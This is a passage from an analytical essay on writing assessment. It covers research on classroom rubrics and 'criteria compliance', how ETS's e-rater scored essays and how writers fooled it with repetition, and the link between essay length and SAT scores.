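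Very little of this evidence concerns writing, and an audit of writing scores in the 1990s would have been difficult. NAEP had a long-term writing test, but students completed only five or six tasks on it, and in 2000 officials discovered that the results changed with the method of analysis. The board in charge withdrew the data, including the results for 1994 and 1996. The main NAEP writing test continued, with 20 questions at each grade from 1998. But essay questions also vary in difficulty, which complicates any comparison. A state's average may rise simply because it set an easier topic.

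IES's *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability* describes a later research project that proposed adding audit questions to the state test, written so that coaching for the usual questions would not help. The researchers could then look for score inflation at each school. For a writing test, the equivalent might be an occasional task that no published guide had covered, such as a reply to somebody else's argument. A class that did well on the usual essay and badly on the reply would probably have learned the essay plan without much of the reasoning.

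## Whether classroom rubrics improve writing or only compliance

Ordinary classrooms lack most of the pressures that distorted the state tests. Teachers can also explain a rubric before students write, then ask them for a second draft. Supporters argue that students in these conditions use the criteria to learn what good writing involves, while critics think they mostly learn to supply whatever the criteria mention. Students who have seen a rubric tend to score higher on it, but both sides would expect this, so the higher scores don't show which side is right.

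### Criteria that are too narrow or too vague

James Popham, a testing specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, supported rubrics but called the vast majority "instructionally fraudulent". In ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), Popham complained that many criteria fitted only one task. In one test, students saw a cross-section of a vacuum bottle and had to identify which materials people needed to invent before such bottles could be widely used. Every criterion in the rubric concerned the features of that picture, so the rubric taught students nothing they could use on another question. Other criteria were too general to show students what made a response superior. Popham recommended three to five criteria that teachers could teach and students could apply to many tasks, such as organisation and supporting detail, even if scorers then agreed less often.

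This advice is sensible for teaching, but a criterion that applies to many tasks also lets students prepare without knowing the task. They may learn to choose good supporting details, or they may just learn to add a sentence beginning "for example". A prepared answer would do badly on the vacuum bottle criteria, as long as the question stayed secret. Popham saw part of the danger and warned that students taught to one performance test may do poorly on a different test of the same skill.

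### The case against giving students the criteria

Kohn thought better design would not help. He could accept a teacher briefly consulting a rubric while planning a unit, but not students writing with one in front of them. Mindy Nathan, a Michigan teacher, told him that students who were used to rubrics seemed unable to work without a grid that gave every required item a point value, and that they had lost confidence in their own thinking and avoided risks. Kohn's explanation comes from research on motivation. Students who pay too much attention to how well they are doing tend to think more superficially and give up sooner when they fail, and a rubric gives them more to pay attention to. But he acknowledged that any assessment can have this effect, so the research doesn't show how much harm a rubric does beyond that of an ordinary grade.

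In *Rethinking Rubrics in Writing Assessment* (2006), which Kohn quotes with approval, Maja Wilson argued that a few rows of neat boxes leave out the complexity "that breathes life into good writing", so an essay can score well in every row without being good. She wanted readers to draw the criteria for judging each piece from the piece itself.

The complaint predates modern rubrics. Borman's *De-grading Assessment* applies Wilson's argument to law schools and describes a 1918 classroom trial of the Hillegas scale, a set of ranked sample compositions that teachers compare with students' work. Students used the scale to grade one another's essays, and the class eventually revolted. One student had found that a composition would get a very high mark by the scale but was "not satisfactory at all", because the writer had not developed the topic by the assigned method.

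Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, explained why a longer list of criteria would not solve the problem. An experienced marker weighs many qualities at once and notices some of them only when a particular essay has or lacks them. Suppose a student writes a vivid, orderly account of a grandfather's funeral but spoils it with a joke in the last line. The marker sees immediately that the joke is a mistake, but is unlikely to have included a criterion about jokes. Adding one would not help with the next unforeseen fault, and might penalise an essay in which a joke works. Sadler concluded that no set of criteria, however large or carefully chosen, can fully represent such a judgment. He recommended judging the work as a whole and naming the criteria that emerge from it.

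If Sadler is right, every rubric omits something that a student can neglect without losing marks. Students may still attend to it, though, and an incomplete list may be no worse than none. The 1961 ETS study showed that markers without preset criteria disagree a great deal.

Torrance (2007), in *Assessment as learning*, had more evidence than most critics. His study of education and training after compulsory schooling covered academic and vocational courses, workplace training and adult education. Torrance found that clear criteria made it easier to coach students, give them practice and tell them how to improve, but also encouraged students to do whatever would earn the qualification. He concluded that "criteria compliance" was replacing learning. These courses combined published criteria with a lot of coaching, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a teacher handing out a rubric.

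### Three essays in two California schools

Goodrich Andrade (2001) tried to isolate that effect in *The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write*. During the 1996–97 school year, 242 eighth-graders in nine classes at two schools in Southern California wrote three essays about a month apart. Everyone was asked for two drafts. Some classes also received a rubric before they started, with less than forty minutes of explanation. The differences below account for earlier grades and test scores, among other factors.

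| Essay | Essays marked | Difference with the rubric, on a 4-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 106 | 0.00 |
| Autobiographical journey | 37 | 0.49 higher |
| Historical fiction or personal challenge | 160 | No significant difference overall; girls 0.31 lower |

Only the second essay assignment showed a statistically significant benefit, and just 11 of its 37 essays came from students without the rubric. The girls' lower scores on the third could easily be due to chance. Goodrich Andrade suggested that the first rubric was hard for students to understand and that the third essay clashed with end-of-year graduation requirements. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known.

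The students did learn what the rubrics contained. About three weeks after the last essay, they answered a questionnaire about how teachers decide whether work is excellent or only very good. At one school, students who had received rubrics mentioned word choice 20 times, while the other students never mentioned it and tended to list qualities such as spelling and neatness. One student with rubrics wrote that an A essay would have "a lot of good expressions and big words". That student had learned that word choice matters, but had also adopted much the same proxy for it as Page's program.

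The rubric for the autobiographical essays asked for dialogue and, at the top level, a general lesson learned from the journey. Students with the rubric paid more attention to dialogue but usually wrote very little of it, and they often tacked the lesson on at the end. Goodrich Andrade called some of these attempts "clunky" but thought the students were learning about writing by making them. A critic would call the same sentences compliance. Both descriptions may be right, since students who wrote dialogue badly to satisfy the rubric still tried the technique.

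The marks can't show whether the students wrote better or only complied with the rubrics, because Goodrich Andrade and three assistants scored the essays with essentially the same rubrics the students had received. They gave each essay a mark from 1 to 4 on every criterion and averaged the marks. The autobiographical rubric had seven criteria. Adding dialogue to a plain description of the characters could raise the mark for characters from 2 to 3. A closing moral could raise the mark for insight from 3 to 4, and breaking an orderly story into five paragraphs could raise the mark for organisation from 2 to 3. Together, these changes would add 3/7, or 0.43, to the average, which is most of the 0.49 difference. The gain could have come from such changes, though this doesn't prove that it did.

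The same problem affects any experiment of this kind. Let $\delta_Q$ be the extra marks that students with the rubric earn by writing better, and $\delta_C$ the extra marks they earn by meeting the criteria without writing better. If researchers mark both groups with the students' own rubric, the difference between the groups is

$$D_{\text{same}} = \delta_Q + \delta_C.$$

Random assignment doesn't separate the two terms, because the rubric causes both, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of their sum more precise. As with Koretz's audit tests, researchers need a second outcome that is unrelated to the rubric. The difference between groups on that outcome should be close to $\delta_Q$ alone. For example, judges who had never seen the rubric could decide which essays were better, although tidy paragraphs and a closing moral might impress them too.

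### What the reviews found

Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, extracted 93 passages from 27 publications that criticised rubrics and sorted them into six themes. With only a few exceptions, they found the critics' evidence "neither direct nor strong". Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and they commonly assumed that rubrics are used only for high-stakes tests or final grades. The criticism about anecdotes seems fair to Kohn, whose direct evidence about students using rubrics, apart from Mabry's "vacuous" finding, consists largely of remarks by one teacher and a sixth-grader.

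Their answer to Torrance's charge of criteria compliance is less convincing. As Campbell and Bokhove summarise it in *Revitalising rubrics*, the literature tends to show the opposite, with students using rubrics to understand expectations, regulate their own learning and do better on the task. But students who only wanted to comply would also try to understand expectations, and they would also do better if the teacher marked the task with the rubric.

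Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, investigated why some experiments with rubrics worked better than others. They started from their own 2023 meta-analysis of 54 comparisons from 21 studies. After a correction for unpublished results, students with rubrics were ahead by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to put the average student with a rubric above about two-thirds of those without one. In the twelve studies that measured both groups before and after, the advantage was 0.38 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.75. The gains on whatever the studies measured are therefore probably real, but their size is very uncertain.

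Jonsson and colleagues call the research on Kohn's worry about confidence inconclusive, but they also cite a 2017 meta-analysis in which students who used rubrics reported less belief in their own ability afterwards than students who did not.

The 2025 review included the 15 studies that scored at least 7 on a quality scale with seven criteria, each worth up to two points. This scale was itself an analytic rubric, and a study with weak measures of performance could still qualify by scoring well on other criteria. In the more successful studies, someone usually explained the rubric and how to use it, and students produced work, received feedback or assessed themselves, and then revised. In one of them, elementary school students underlined key phrases in the rubric, such as "clearly states an opinion", and then marked where their draft met the requirement. If they couldn't find a place, they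 wrote themselves a reminder to add it. The effects in this study ranged from 0.66 to 0.99. The exercise would help a child who had forgotten to state an opinion, but it also trains students very directly to comply with the rubric.

Grouping the 15 studies by the kind of work students did shows where the gains were. The averages below count each study once.

| Work | Studies | Range of effects | Average effect |
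|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in language classes | 7 | −0.25 to 1.62 | 0.61 |
| Science, mathematics or engineering | 4 | −0.07 to 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Other (online discussion, writing test questions, analysing landscapes) | 4 | −0.18 to 1.41 | 0.62 |

Four studies are too few for a firm conclusion, but Jonsson and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for the low effects in science. In one study, fourth-graders had to explain whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or as loose crystals. The four criteria in their rubric were science words, details, all the parts of an answer and an explanation that made sense. None of these explains how sugar dissolves, and the effects were −0.07 and −0.05. Markers scored the answers on the same four criteria, so a child might have gained marks just by adding details and science words, but the children with the rubric did no better. A rubric evidently doesn't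 guarantee compliance, and this result gives little support to the criticism that rubrics improve only what they mention.

None of the 15 studies in the review clearly used an independent outcome, although some may have. Jonsson and colleagues compared the studies on several points, including when students received the rubric, whether anyone explained it and whether students could revise, but not on how researchers marked the final work. Goodrich Andrade's study and the sugar study used the students' criteria or very similar ones, and another science study used its rubric for both teaching and assessment. The mathematics study gave too little detail about its marking for the reviewers to tell. The engineering study probably came closest to an independent outcome because it tested acquired knowledge, but it also used rubrics to evaluate that knowledge, and six of its eight effects were 0.11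 or less. The review's average gain of 0.45 is therefore good evidence that rubrics raise marks, but much weaker evidence that they improve writing.

Some rubrics are harder to satisfy without doing the work well. Campbell and Bokhove contrast a requirement that a history essay "has three sources" with one that it use a variety of relevant, credible sources. A student can meet the first by listing any three books, but has to judge the sources to meet the second. The marker has to judge them too, so markers will probably agree less often.

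Campbell and Bokhove also suggest a "disappearing rubric", from which the teacher gradually removes parts over the school year as students absorb the criteria. They propose it as a teaching method, but it could also test what students have learned, with little extra work. If students have learned to write better, most of the improvement should remain after the rubric is gone, including on a kind of essay it never covered.

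## How e-rater scored essays and the first attempt to fool it, 1999 to 2006

A scoring program measures an essay's features and doesn't read it as a teacher with a rubric must. ETS had been using its own program, e-rater, since 1999 and wanted to know how badly a determined writer could mislead it. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited specialists to write essays that the program would score too high or too low. Three of the five researchers had co-written ETS's 1998 report on the prototype, so they had some reason to hope that the specialists would fail.

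### Twenty-seven writers against the program

The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors, ETS's own writing-assessment specialists and the coordinator of a university language centre. According to a later summary of the study by Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), the writers received a description of e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it searched for.

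The first version of e-rater worked much like Page's program but used more linguistic features. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) reports that ETS normally trained it on at least 250 essays per question that human readers had already marked. E-rater could extract 50 to 60 features from each essay, and a regression that added features one at a time kept the most useful, usually 8 to 12. The set could differ between questions. Some features concerned sentence structure, such as subordinate clauses and verbs like "would" and "might". Others were cue words that usually mark a step in an argument, such as "in conclusion" or "certainly". The rest compared the essay's vocabulary with that of essays at each mark. Length was not a feature, but a longer essay has room for more clauses and cue words.

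Each writer received two questions from the writing section of the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. The issue question stated an opinion on a topic of general interest and asked for the writer's own view. The argument question asked the writer to assess the logic of someone else's argument, not to agree or disagree with it. For each question, the researchers asked for one essay that e-rater would overrate and one that it would underrate, with the writer's reasons for expecting this. They received 63 essays. Two trained readers scored them on the usual 1 to 6 scale, with 0 for off-topic essays. The readers knew the general purpose of the study but not what each writer was trying to do.

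The same research group had measured agreement on ordinary GRE essays the year before, which gives a useful comparison.

| | Ordinary essays | Essays written to mislead e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers gave the same mark | 68% | 52% |
| Two readers were within one point | 99% | 92% |
| E-rater and a reader gave the same mark | 48% | 34% |
| E-rater and a reader were within one point | 93–94% | 65% |

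Two people choosing marks from 1 to 6 at random would come within a point of each other 44% of the time, so 65% is closer to chance than to the human figure. The effect is clearer in the correlations. The two readers' marks still correlated with each other at .82, about the same as on ordinary essays, but e-rater's marks correlated with theirs at only .42 and .37.

Writers found it much easier to make e-rater overrate an essay than underrate one. Of the 30 essays they expected it to overrate, 26 got a higher mark from e-rater than from the readers. Of the 24 they expected it to underrate, only 10 got a lower mark. The other nine essays came without a prediction. Both counts include half-point gaps, which mean little because e-rater gave whole marks and the researchers compared them with the average of two readers' marks. A half-point gap can appear just because the readers differed by one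 point. Counting only gaps of at least a full point, e-rater overrated 20 of the 30 essays, 8 of them by two points or more, and underrated 6 of the 24.

Part of this difference may come from how e-rater distributed its marks rather than from clever tricks. Its marks clustered around the middle of the scale more than readers' marks did, so it tended to score very bad essays higher than readers did and very good ones lower. It was therefore easier to get too high a score this way than too low a one, because a very bad essay is easier to write than an excellent one.

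The most successful trick, and the crudest, was to repeat the same paragraphs several times, or to repeat one paragraph after rewording its first sentence, changing a few key words and shuffling the other sentences. Other writers rambled, missed the point or argued illogically, but used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, adds that some of the essays with repeated paragraphs got the top mark of 6 from e-rater and very low marks from human readers. So did some that borrowed key phrases from the question and agreed with the argument they were supposed to analyse. Their vocabulary would have been close to that of a good answer, and e-rater had no measure of whether the writer had done the task.

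E-rater gave unfairly low marks to essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions. Both results fit its scoring method, which counted cue words such as "furthermore" and compared an essay's vocabulary with that of good essays on the same topic. A subtle transition may contain no cue word, and a comparison with *Middlemarch* adds words to an essay about public transport that other good essays on the topic don't contain.

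The study shows that e-rater's high agreement with human raters on ordinary essays did not extend to essays written to fool it. It can't show how often real test takers fooled the program, because it used only 63 essays by well-informed volunteers. Most test takers had never seen a briefing like the one the volunteers received, although a determined coach could find technical reports on e-rater on the ETS website. ETS responded to the study by adding filters. According to Powers and colleagues, later versions sent essays with this kind of repetition directly to human raters without an e-rater score.

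### Pasting the same text twice

A student found the same trick without a briefing. According to FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)*, Zachary VanDerwerker, whose mother campaigned against Virginia's state tests, tried the ETS scoring program at his school. Asked to describe the school to somebody who had never seen it, he typed "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked" repeatedly until he had a paragraph, and used that paragraph eight times. The program gave him a 4, the highest mark, which was supposed to mean specific details, good organisation and some variety of sentence structure.

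Zachary's mother, Mickey VanDerwerker, then pasted in the opening paragraphs of a Stephen King story in answer to a question about the qualities of a good friend. They earned a 3. When she pasted them in twice, they earned a 4. These are anecdotes from a family with a cause, and nobody controlled the conditions, but a 4 for Zachary's own essay seems hard to justify under any conditions.

IntelliMetric, a rival program that helped Seton Hall University place new students in writing courses, had the same weakness as ETS's e-rater. In *ACCUPLACER's Essay-Scoring Technology*, Jones joined pairs of real student essays and submitted each pair as one essay. Two essays that had each scored 6 out of 12 scored 9 together. Two that had each scored 7 took opposite sides on whether people should work a second job, and together they scored 10. Another pair of 7s, one about technology and one about second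 jobs, scored 9 together, including a 9 for focus. Most colleges that used the test required an 8 or 9 for their regular first-year English course, so each pair turned two essays that would have fallen short into one that qualified.

Jones still thought IntelliMetric placed most students reliably. The average mark from three human readers, including Jones, matched the program's exactly on 103 of 138 essays and differed by more than a point on only two. This is a generous estimate of agreement, because the readers had studied essays grouped by the program's marks to adjust their standards to the program's. A program can score two essays stuck together absurdly without much effect on its average agreement with readers, because students rarely hand in such essays.

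One of Jones's examples did come from a real student, who wrote that computers were "the most largest affect" and whose sentences were often hard to follow. The software gave the essay a 9. Jones thought the student needed the intensive version of the course, but the chief reader for the testing program agreed with the software's score. This suggests that some complaints about the software stemmed from disagreement with the human standard it imitated.

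### What version 2 measured

ETS then rebuilt e-rater around a small set of features that it could explain to teachers. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe ten features, which were the same for every question. They also designed the features to be relatively independent of essay length.

Four of the features measure errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. To find errors, the program learned from a large collection of edited text how often each pair of adjacent words, or of parts of speech, normally occurs. It then looked for pairs in the student's essay that are much rarer than they should be. "They was" is an easy case. The style checks covered matters such as very long sentences, very short ones and words repeated too often. For each of the four categories, the program divided the number of errors by the number of words and took a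 logarithm. Written so that a higher value is better, the feature is

$$-\ln\left(\frac{\text{errors}+1}{\text{words}}\right).$$

The added 1 allows for essays with no errors, which would otherwise all have a rate of zero. It also gives longer essays a small advantage. An error-free essay of 150 words gets 5.01 and one of 300 words gets 5.70. This is fairly sensible, since it is harder to avoid mistakes in a longer essay, but a writer can also improve the rate by adding simple sentences that are easy to get right.

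The fifth feature, organisation, compares the essay with a five-paragraph plan. The plan's eight parts are an introduction, three main points, a supporting idea for each point, and a conclusion. ETS divided each new essay into parts with a separate program, trained on essays in which people had labelled parts such as the thesis, main points and supporting ideas. Attali and Burstein give the example of a student who argues that people should choose their own careers. The essay has an introduction, a conclusion and two main points. Only one point has support, a story about an unhappy doctor who became a teacher. The essay therefore lacks a third main point and two supporting ideas, and would lose credit for each missing part.

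A fourth main point added nothing to the organisation score, so a student could not keep raising it by pasting in more paragraphs. Critics who said that e-rater simply counted paragraphs were therefore wrong about this version, at least about its organisation feature. But the formula did set a fixed number of main points, and an essay that explored one good reason thoroughly fell short of that number. The formula rewarded the same essay plan that Hillocks had found teachers drilling for the state tests.

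Development, the sixth feature, was the average length of the parts. It was a proxy for how fully the writer explained each idea, and a writer could raise it by saying everything twice. The number of parts multiplied by their average length is roughly the length of the essay, so organisation and development together rewarded length up to a point, even though neither counted words directly.

Two more features concern word choice. One uses an index of how common each word is in English, and the other is average word length in letters. Page used similar proxies for diction in the 1960s, and e-rater's have the same weakness, since neither shows whether a word belongs in its sentence.

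The last two features compare the essay's vocabulary with that of training essays on the same question. The program first gives each word $i$ in the essay a weight,

$$W_i = \frac{F_i}{\max F}\,\log\frac{N}{N_i},$$

where $F_i$ is how often the word occurs in the essay, $\max F$ is the count for the essay's most frequent word, $N$ is the number of training essays and $N_i$ is the number that contain the word. A word found in every training essay gets a weight of zero, because $\log 1 = 0$, while a word found in only a few gets a large one. The program makes a similar list of weights for the training essays at each mark from 1 to 6. It then calculates the cosine between the essay's list and each of the six, a measure of similarity that depends on the proportions of the weights and ignores their overall size. One feature is the mark whose essays are most similar to the new one. The other is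 the similarity to essays with the top mark.

Like most of Page's counts, this calculation ignores word order, so an essay that says a curfew prevents crime would get the same values as one that says crime prevents a curfew.

Pasting a text in twice, however, should have raised the score much less in version 2. It doubles both $F_i$ and $\max F$, so the two vocabulary comparisons don't change. The average word length, rarity and length of the parts don't change either. The error rates improve slightly because of the added 1, unless the style check penalises the repeated words. The main gain would come from organisation, if the copy supplied main points that the original lacked, but only up to three main points.

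### Two essays under the scoring rule

To combine the ten features, e-rater first standardises each one by subtracting its average in the training essays and dividing by its standard deviation. The result, $z_k$, is 0 for a typical essay and 1 for an essay one standard deviation above average on that feature. Each $z_k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the weights add up to 1. The program takes the weighted average and rescales it:

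$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k z_k, \qquad \text{score} = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{S-\bar S}{s}.$$

Here $\bar S$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S$ in the training essays, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are those of one human reader's marks on the same essays. Unlike version 1's marks, the rescaled marks are as spread out as a reader's. Attali and Burstein acknowledged that bunching marks in the middle usually improves agreement figures, but they thought the marks of a program serving as a second rater should vary as much as the first rater's.

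Suppose two students discuss whether their town should set an evening curfew for teenagers. Student A gives three reasons for it, each with a sentence or two of support, such as "A mandatory curfew would significantly enhance adolescents' educational responsibilities." Student B gives one reason against it: "My brother closes the bakery at ten. Under this rule he would break the law every Friday by walking home." B then considers an exception for jobs and explains why the police would have trouble enforcing it.

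The numbers below are invented for illustration, but the weights follow the general pattern Attali and Burstein report, in which organisation and development usually count most and the two topic features together account for 15% on average. The example assumes $\mu = 3.5$, $\sigma = 1.3$, $\bar S = 0$ and $s = 0.5$, so the score is $3.5 + 2.6S$.

| Feature | Weight | A's value | A's contribution | B's value | B's contribution |
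|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | .07 | 0.4 | .028 | 0.6 | .042 |
| Usage | .08 | 0.5 | .040 | 0.5 | .040 |
| Mechanics | .07 | 0.6 | .042 | 0.3 | .021 |
| Style | .05 | −0.2 | −.010 | 0.6 | .030 |
| Organisation | .27 | 1.0 | .270 | −1.4 | −.378 |
| Development | .18 | 0.3 | .054 | 1.2 | .216 |
| Word rarity | .07 | 0.8 | .056 | −0.3 | −.021 |
| Word length | .06 | 0.9 | .054 | −0.4 | −.024 |
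| Mark with most similar vocabulary | .08 | 0.5 | .040 | 0.5 | .040 |
| Similarity to top essays | .07 | 0.6 | .042 | −0.1 | −.007 |
| Weighted average, $S$ | | | .616 | | −.041 |
| Score | | | 5.1 | | 3.4 |

Student A gets a 5 and Student B a 3, although many readers would prefer B's essay. Almost all the difference comes from organisation. B scores higher on development, which partly rewards the longer discussion, but not by enough to make up for the missing points.

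If Student B split the bakery argument into three short points, with a little support for each, organisation might rise to 1.0 while development fell to 0.3. The score would rise by about 1.3, to 4.7, without any new ideas. Student A would gain nothing on organisation from a fourth reason, and would lose some of the development score if that reason were shorter than the others. Version 2 no longer rewarded endless repetition, but it still rewarded formulaic essays.

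The new version also used the same features and weights for every question in a testing program. This was cheaper, and arguably fairer, since human readers also used the same rubric for every question. But Powers and colleagues had warned in 2000 that a single general model might make a test easier to coach for or fool. A coach could now give the same advice for every question, whereas the old version would have required guessing which dozen features mattered for an unknown question.

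Topic vocabulary was the closest thing e-rater had to a measure of content, but it hardly affected the program's agreement with human readers. In *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010) compared models with and without the two topic features. Leaving out these features reduced the correlation with a reader's marks from .80 to .79 on GRE issue questions and from .79 to .76 on argument questions. The researchers concluded that the readers had not given much weight to content. That may be true of readers in a hurry, but the result doesn't establish it, because a list of words measures an essay's argument so poorly that it could add little to the prediction even if readers cared a great deal about the argument.

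### Good faith and the second reader

Attali and Burstein knew that agreement with readers was weak evidence, because a program that looked only at length could agree with them almost as well as they agreed with one another. They offered a better test. Almost 2,000 students in grades 6 to 12 had each written two essays on different questions, so the researchers could check whether a student's mark on one essay predicted the mark on the other. E-rater's marks were more consistent across the two essays than a single reader's. The researchers also estimated how closely human and machine marks would correlate if both were free of random error. With $r_{hm}$ for the correlation between a human mark on one essay and a machine mark on the other, and $r_{hh}$ and $r_{mm}$ for the consistency of each kind of mark, the estimate is

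$$\frac{r_{hm}}{\sqrt{r_{hh}\,r_{mm}}}.$$

For example, values of .58, .55 and .65 for the three correlations would give an estimate of .97. The researchers' own estimate was close to 1, so e-rater ranked these students almost exactly as the average of very many readers would have.

This is strong evidence about students who were practising their writing on an ETS teaching website and had little to gain from tricking it. It doesn't settle the objection that computer scoring might work only when everyone writes in good faith, which Page and a colleague had called the "defensive" objection in 1995. Attali and Burstein noted that the 2001 study was still the only published one to address this objection directly, and they called for more. Version 2 came with separate systems for detecting bad-faith essays, which e-rater flagged instead of scoring.

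For important tests, ETS's main protection was a human reader. On the Graduate Management Admission Test, which business schools use, one person and e-rater each marked every essay, replacing the previous two human readers and halving the human reading. ETS could also argue that a computer never gets tired or impatient, and that using one loses little accuracy as long as a person also reads the essay. The 2000 study had tested this claim on about 900 prospective graduate students by comparing their GRE marks with other evidence of how well they wrote.

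| Other sign of writing skill | E-rater alone | One reader | One reader and e-rater | Two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, as marked by trained essay readers | .24 | .31 | .33 | .38 |
| The same coursework, as marked by professors | .12 | .13 | .15 | .16 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | .27 | .29 | .33 | .34 |
| Students' comparison of themselves with peers | .17 | .24 | .25 | .29 |

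For course grades, adding e-rater to one reader helped nearly as much as adding a second reader. For coursework marked by trained essay readers, adding e-rater raised the correlation by only .02, compared with .07 for a second reader. Test readers and trained coursework readers may share habits that professors don't, which would raise the two-reader correlation for coursework. The figures support ETS's claim that the combination was only slightly worse than two readers. They are not evidence that e-rater could replace both readers, and the 2001 study had warned against using it as the only scorer on important tests.

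The second reader also gives some protection against gaming, because the disagreement is obvious if a person gives a repetitive essay a 1 and e-rater gives it a 6. ETS noted in 2013 that important testing programs typically have procedures for settling differences between raters. Smaller deceptions are harder to catch. Judged against the readers' average marks, a rule that sent an essay to another reader only when the marks differed by two points or more would have caught 8 of the 26 essays that fooled e-rater in 2001. The other 18 would have kept part of their gain.

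A later critic, whose blog post NEPC (the National Education Policy Center) republished, questioned whether good faith made sense when students had to present their ideas and arguments to "a piece of software that will not understand any of them". The concept does make sense for Zachary VanDerwerker, who knew that he was not describing his school. It is less useful for Student A, who may just have followed a teacher's advice. A's essay contains nothing for a bad-faith filter to flag. A hurried reader may also give it a respectable mark, in which case the reader's mark agrees with the software's and nobody looks at the essay again.

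## Essay length and the SAT essay, 2005 to 2021

Writers can also fool human readers, whom ETS relied on to catch essays that fooled e-rater. Much of the evidence comes from the SAT, the College Board's admissions test for American colleges, which included an essay from March 2005 until 2021.

Students had 25 minutes to take a position on a general question, such as whether secrecy is good or bad. *Does Quantity Equal Quality* (Kobrin, Deng and Shaw), a College Board study, describes scoring much like that of the state tests. Two readers each gave the essay a holistic mark, here from 1 to 6, and an expert reader settled differences of more than a point. The score, out of 12, was normally the sum of the two marks. The scoring guide told readers to consider the writer's point of view, reasoning, evidence, organisation and language together. *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors*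 (Winerip, 2005) reports that the rules allowed one reading and two to three minutes per essay.

Karin Klein, an editorial writer, trained as an SAT essay reader and described the experience in *How I Gamed the SAT* in the Los Angeles Times. The College Board checked its readers by how closely they agreed with official marks. To qualify, Klein had to score sets of ten essays and come within a point of the official mark on 90% of them, with an exact match on half the essays in at least one set. Klein found the bottom three marks easy to assign but had trouble telling a 4 from a 5 or a 6. Instead of trying to tell them apart, Klein gave many of the better essays a 5, which could not be more than a point out, and passed all three sets.

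### Guessing the mark from across the room

At a conference in March 2005, Perelman noticed that the longer sample essays seemed to get higher marks. A College Board representative told him he was jumping to conclusions, so he counted the words. Over the next few weeks he studied all 54 graded samples that the College Board had made public: 15 from a book for schools, 23 from its website and 16 that it used to train readers. The shortest, at about 100 words, got a 1, and the longest, at about 400, got a 6. Perelman told Winerip that anyone who graded the essays by length without reading them would "be right over 90 percent of the time". According to Salon's *Testing, testing* (2005), whose author was a family friend of Perelman's, he also correctly guessed the marks of ten samples from their length alone.

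These essays were a poor sample of what students write. The College Board had chosen them to illustrate each score, so they were probably clearer cases than most. They also covered the whole scale, while most real essays fall in the middle. College Board officials told Winerip that readers also rewarded good short essays, but admitted they had not released any examples.

Kobrin and colleagues had a much better sample of 2,820 essays from the first three test dates, chosen to represent the students who took the test. Word count correlated with score at .62, so length accounted for 39% of the variation in scores. One 220-word essay scored 11 out of 12. If the errors follow a normal curve, a formula based on length alone would have predicted the readers' average mark, on the 1 to 6 scale, to within half a point for only about 54% of the essays. Perelman's 90% was therefore a large exaggeration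 for ordinary essays, although .62 is still a strong correlation for something that can be measured without reading the essay.

The study also tested some students' beliefs about what readers liked. The average score rose from 5.6 for essays of one paragraph to 7.7 for essays of five, then fell to 7.2 for essays with more than five. Most of this pattern came from length, since the number of paragraphs made almost no difference once the researchers adjusted for word count. Essays that reached the second page of the answer sheet averaged 7.4, compared with 5.3 for those that didn't. Among essays with the same number of words, those that reached the second page still scored 0.7 points higher. Perhaps large handwriting made an essay look more substantial to a hurried reader. But the adjustment assumes that each extra word raises the score by the same amount. If very short essays do especially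 badly, length may also explain some of the 0.7-point difference.

### Why a correlation is not a reward

The College Board replied to Perelman that longer essays ought to score higher, because a writer needs some space to develop a point of view. Better writers may also write more in 25 minutes because they think of things to say sooner and spend less time on each sentence. If so, readers who ignored length would still give longer essays higher marks on average.

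Suppose a reader's mark is $S = aQ + bL + e$, where $Q$ is the quality of the essay apart from its length, $L$ is its length and $e$ is unrelated noise. Then

$$\operatorname{cov}(L,S) = a\operatorname{cov}(L,Q) + b\operatorname{var}(L).$$

The first term is positive whenever better writers write more, so length can correlate strongly with marks even if $b$, the reward for length itself, is zero. Adding $\Delta L$ words of empty text leaves $Q$ unchanged, so the student gains only $b\,\Delta L$. In the College Board's data, every 77 extra words went with about one more point out of 12. If that were entirely a reward for length, 77 words of padding would earn a point. If it were entirely because better writers write more, the padding would earn nothing, and a reader who found it tiresome might take marks off.

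In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* (2012), Perelman compared tests with different time limits.

| Time to write | Variation in scores that length accounts for |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% |
| 1 hour | About 20% |
| 72 hours | 10% or less |

He also cites a 1990 study of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, in which length accounted for only 1.7% of the variation in grades. These figures weaken the College Board's defence, because if longer essays were generally better, the relationship should not nearly vanish when students have time to write well. The figures are also consistent with quick writers doing best on short tests. But the students, topics and readers differed as well as the time limits. Longer assignments also usually specify a length, and when all the essays are about equally long, length can't explain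 much of the variation in grades.

### The search for a padding experiment

To measure $b$ directly, researchers would have to add empty text to an essay and give the two versions to different readers. Kobrin and colleagues recommended a similar study of essays that shared a topic and examples and differed only in length. In *Wordiness*, an ETS review, Powers (2005) also suggested studying whether length threatened the validity of essay tests. No clean experiment of this kind with SAT readers has been found, but several studies are similar.

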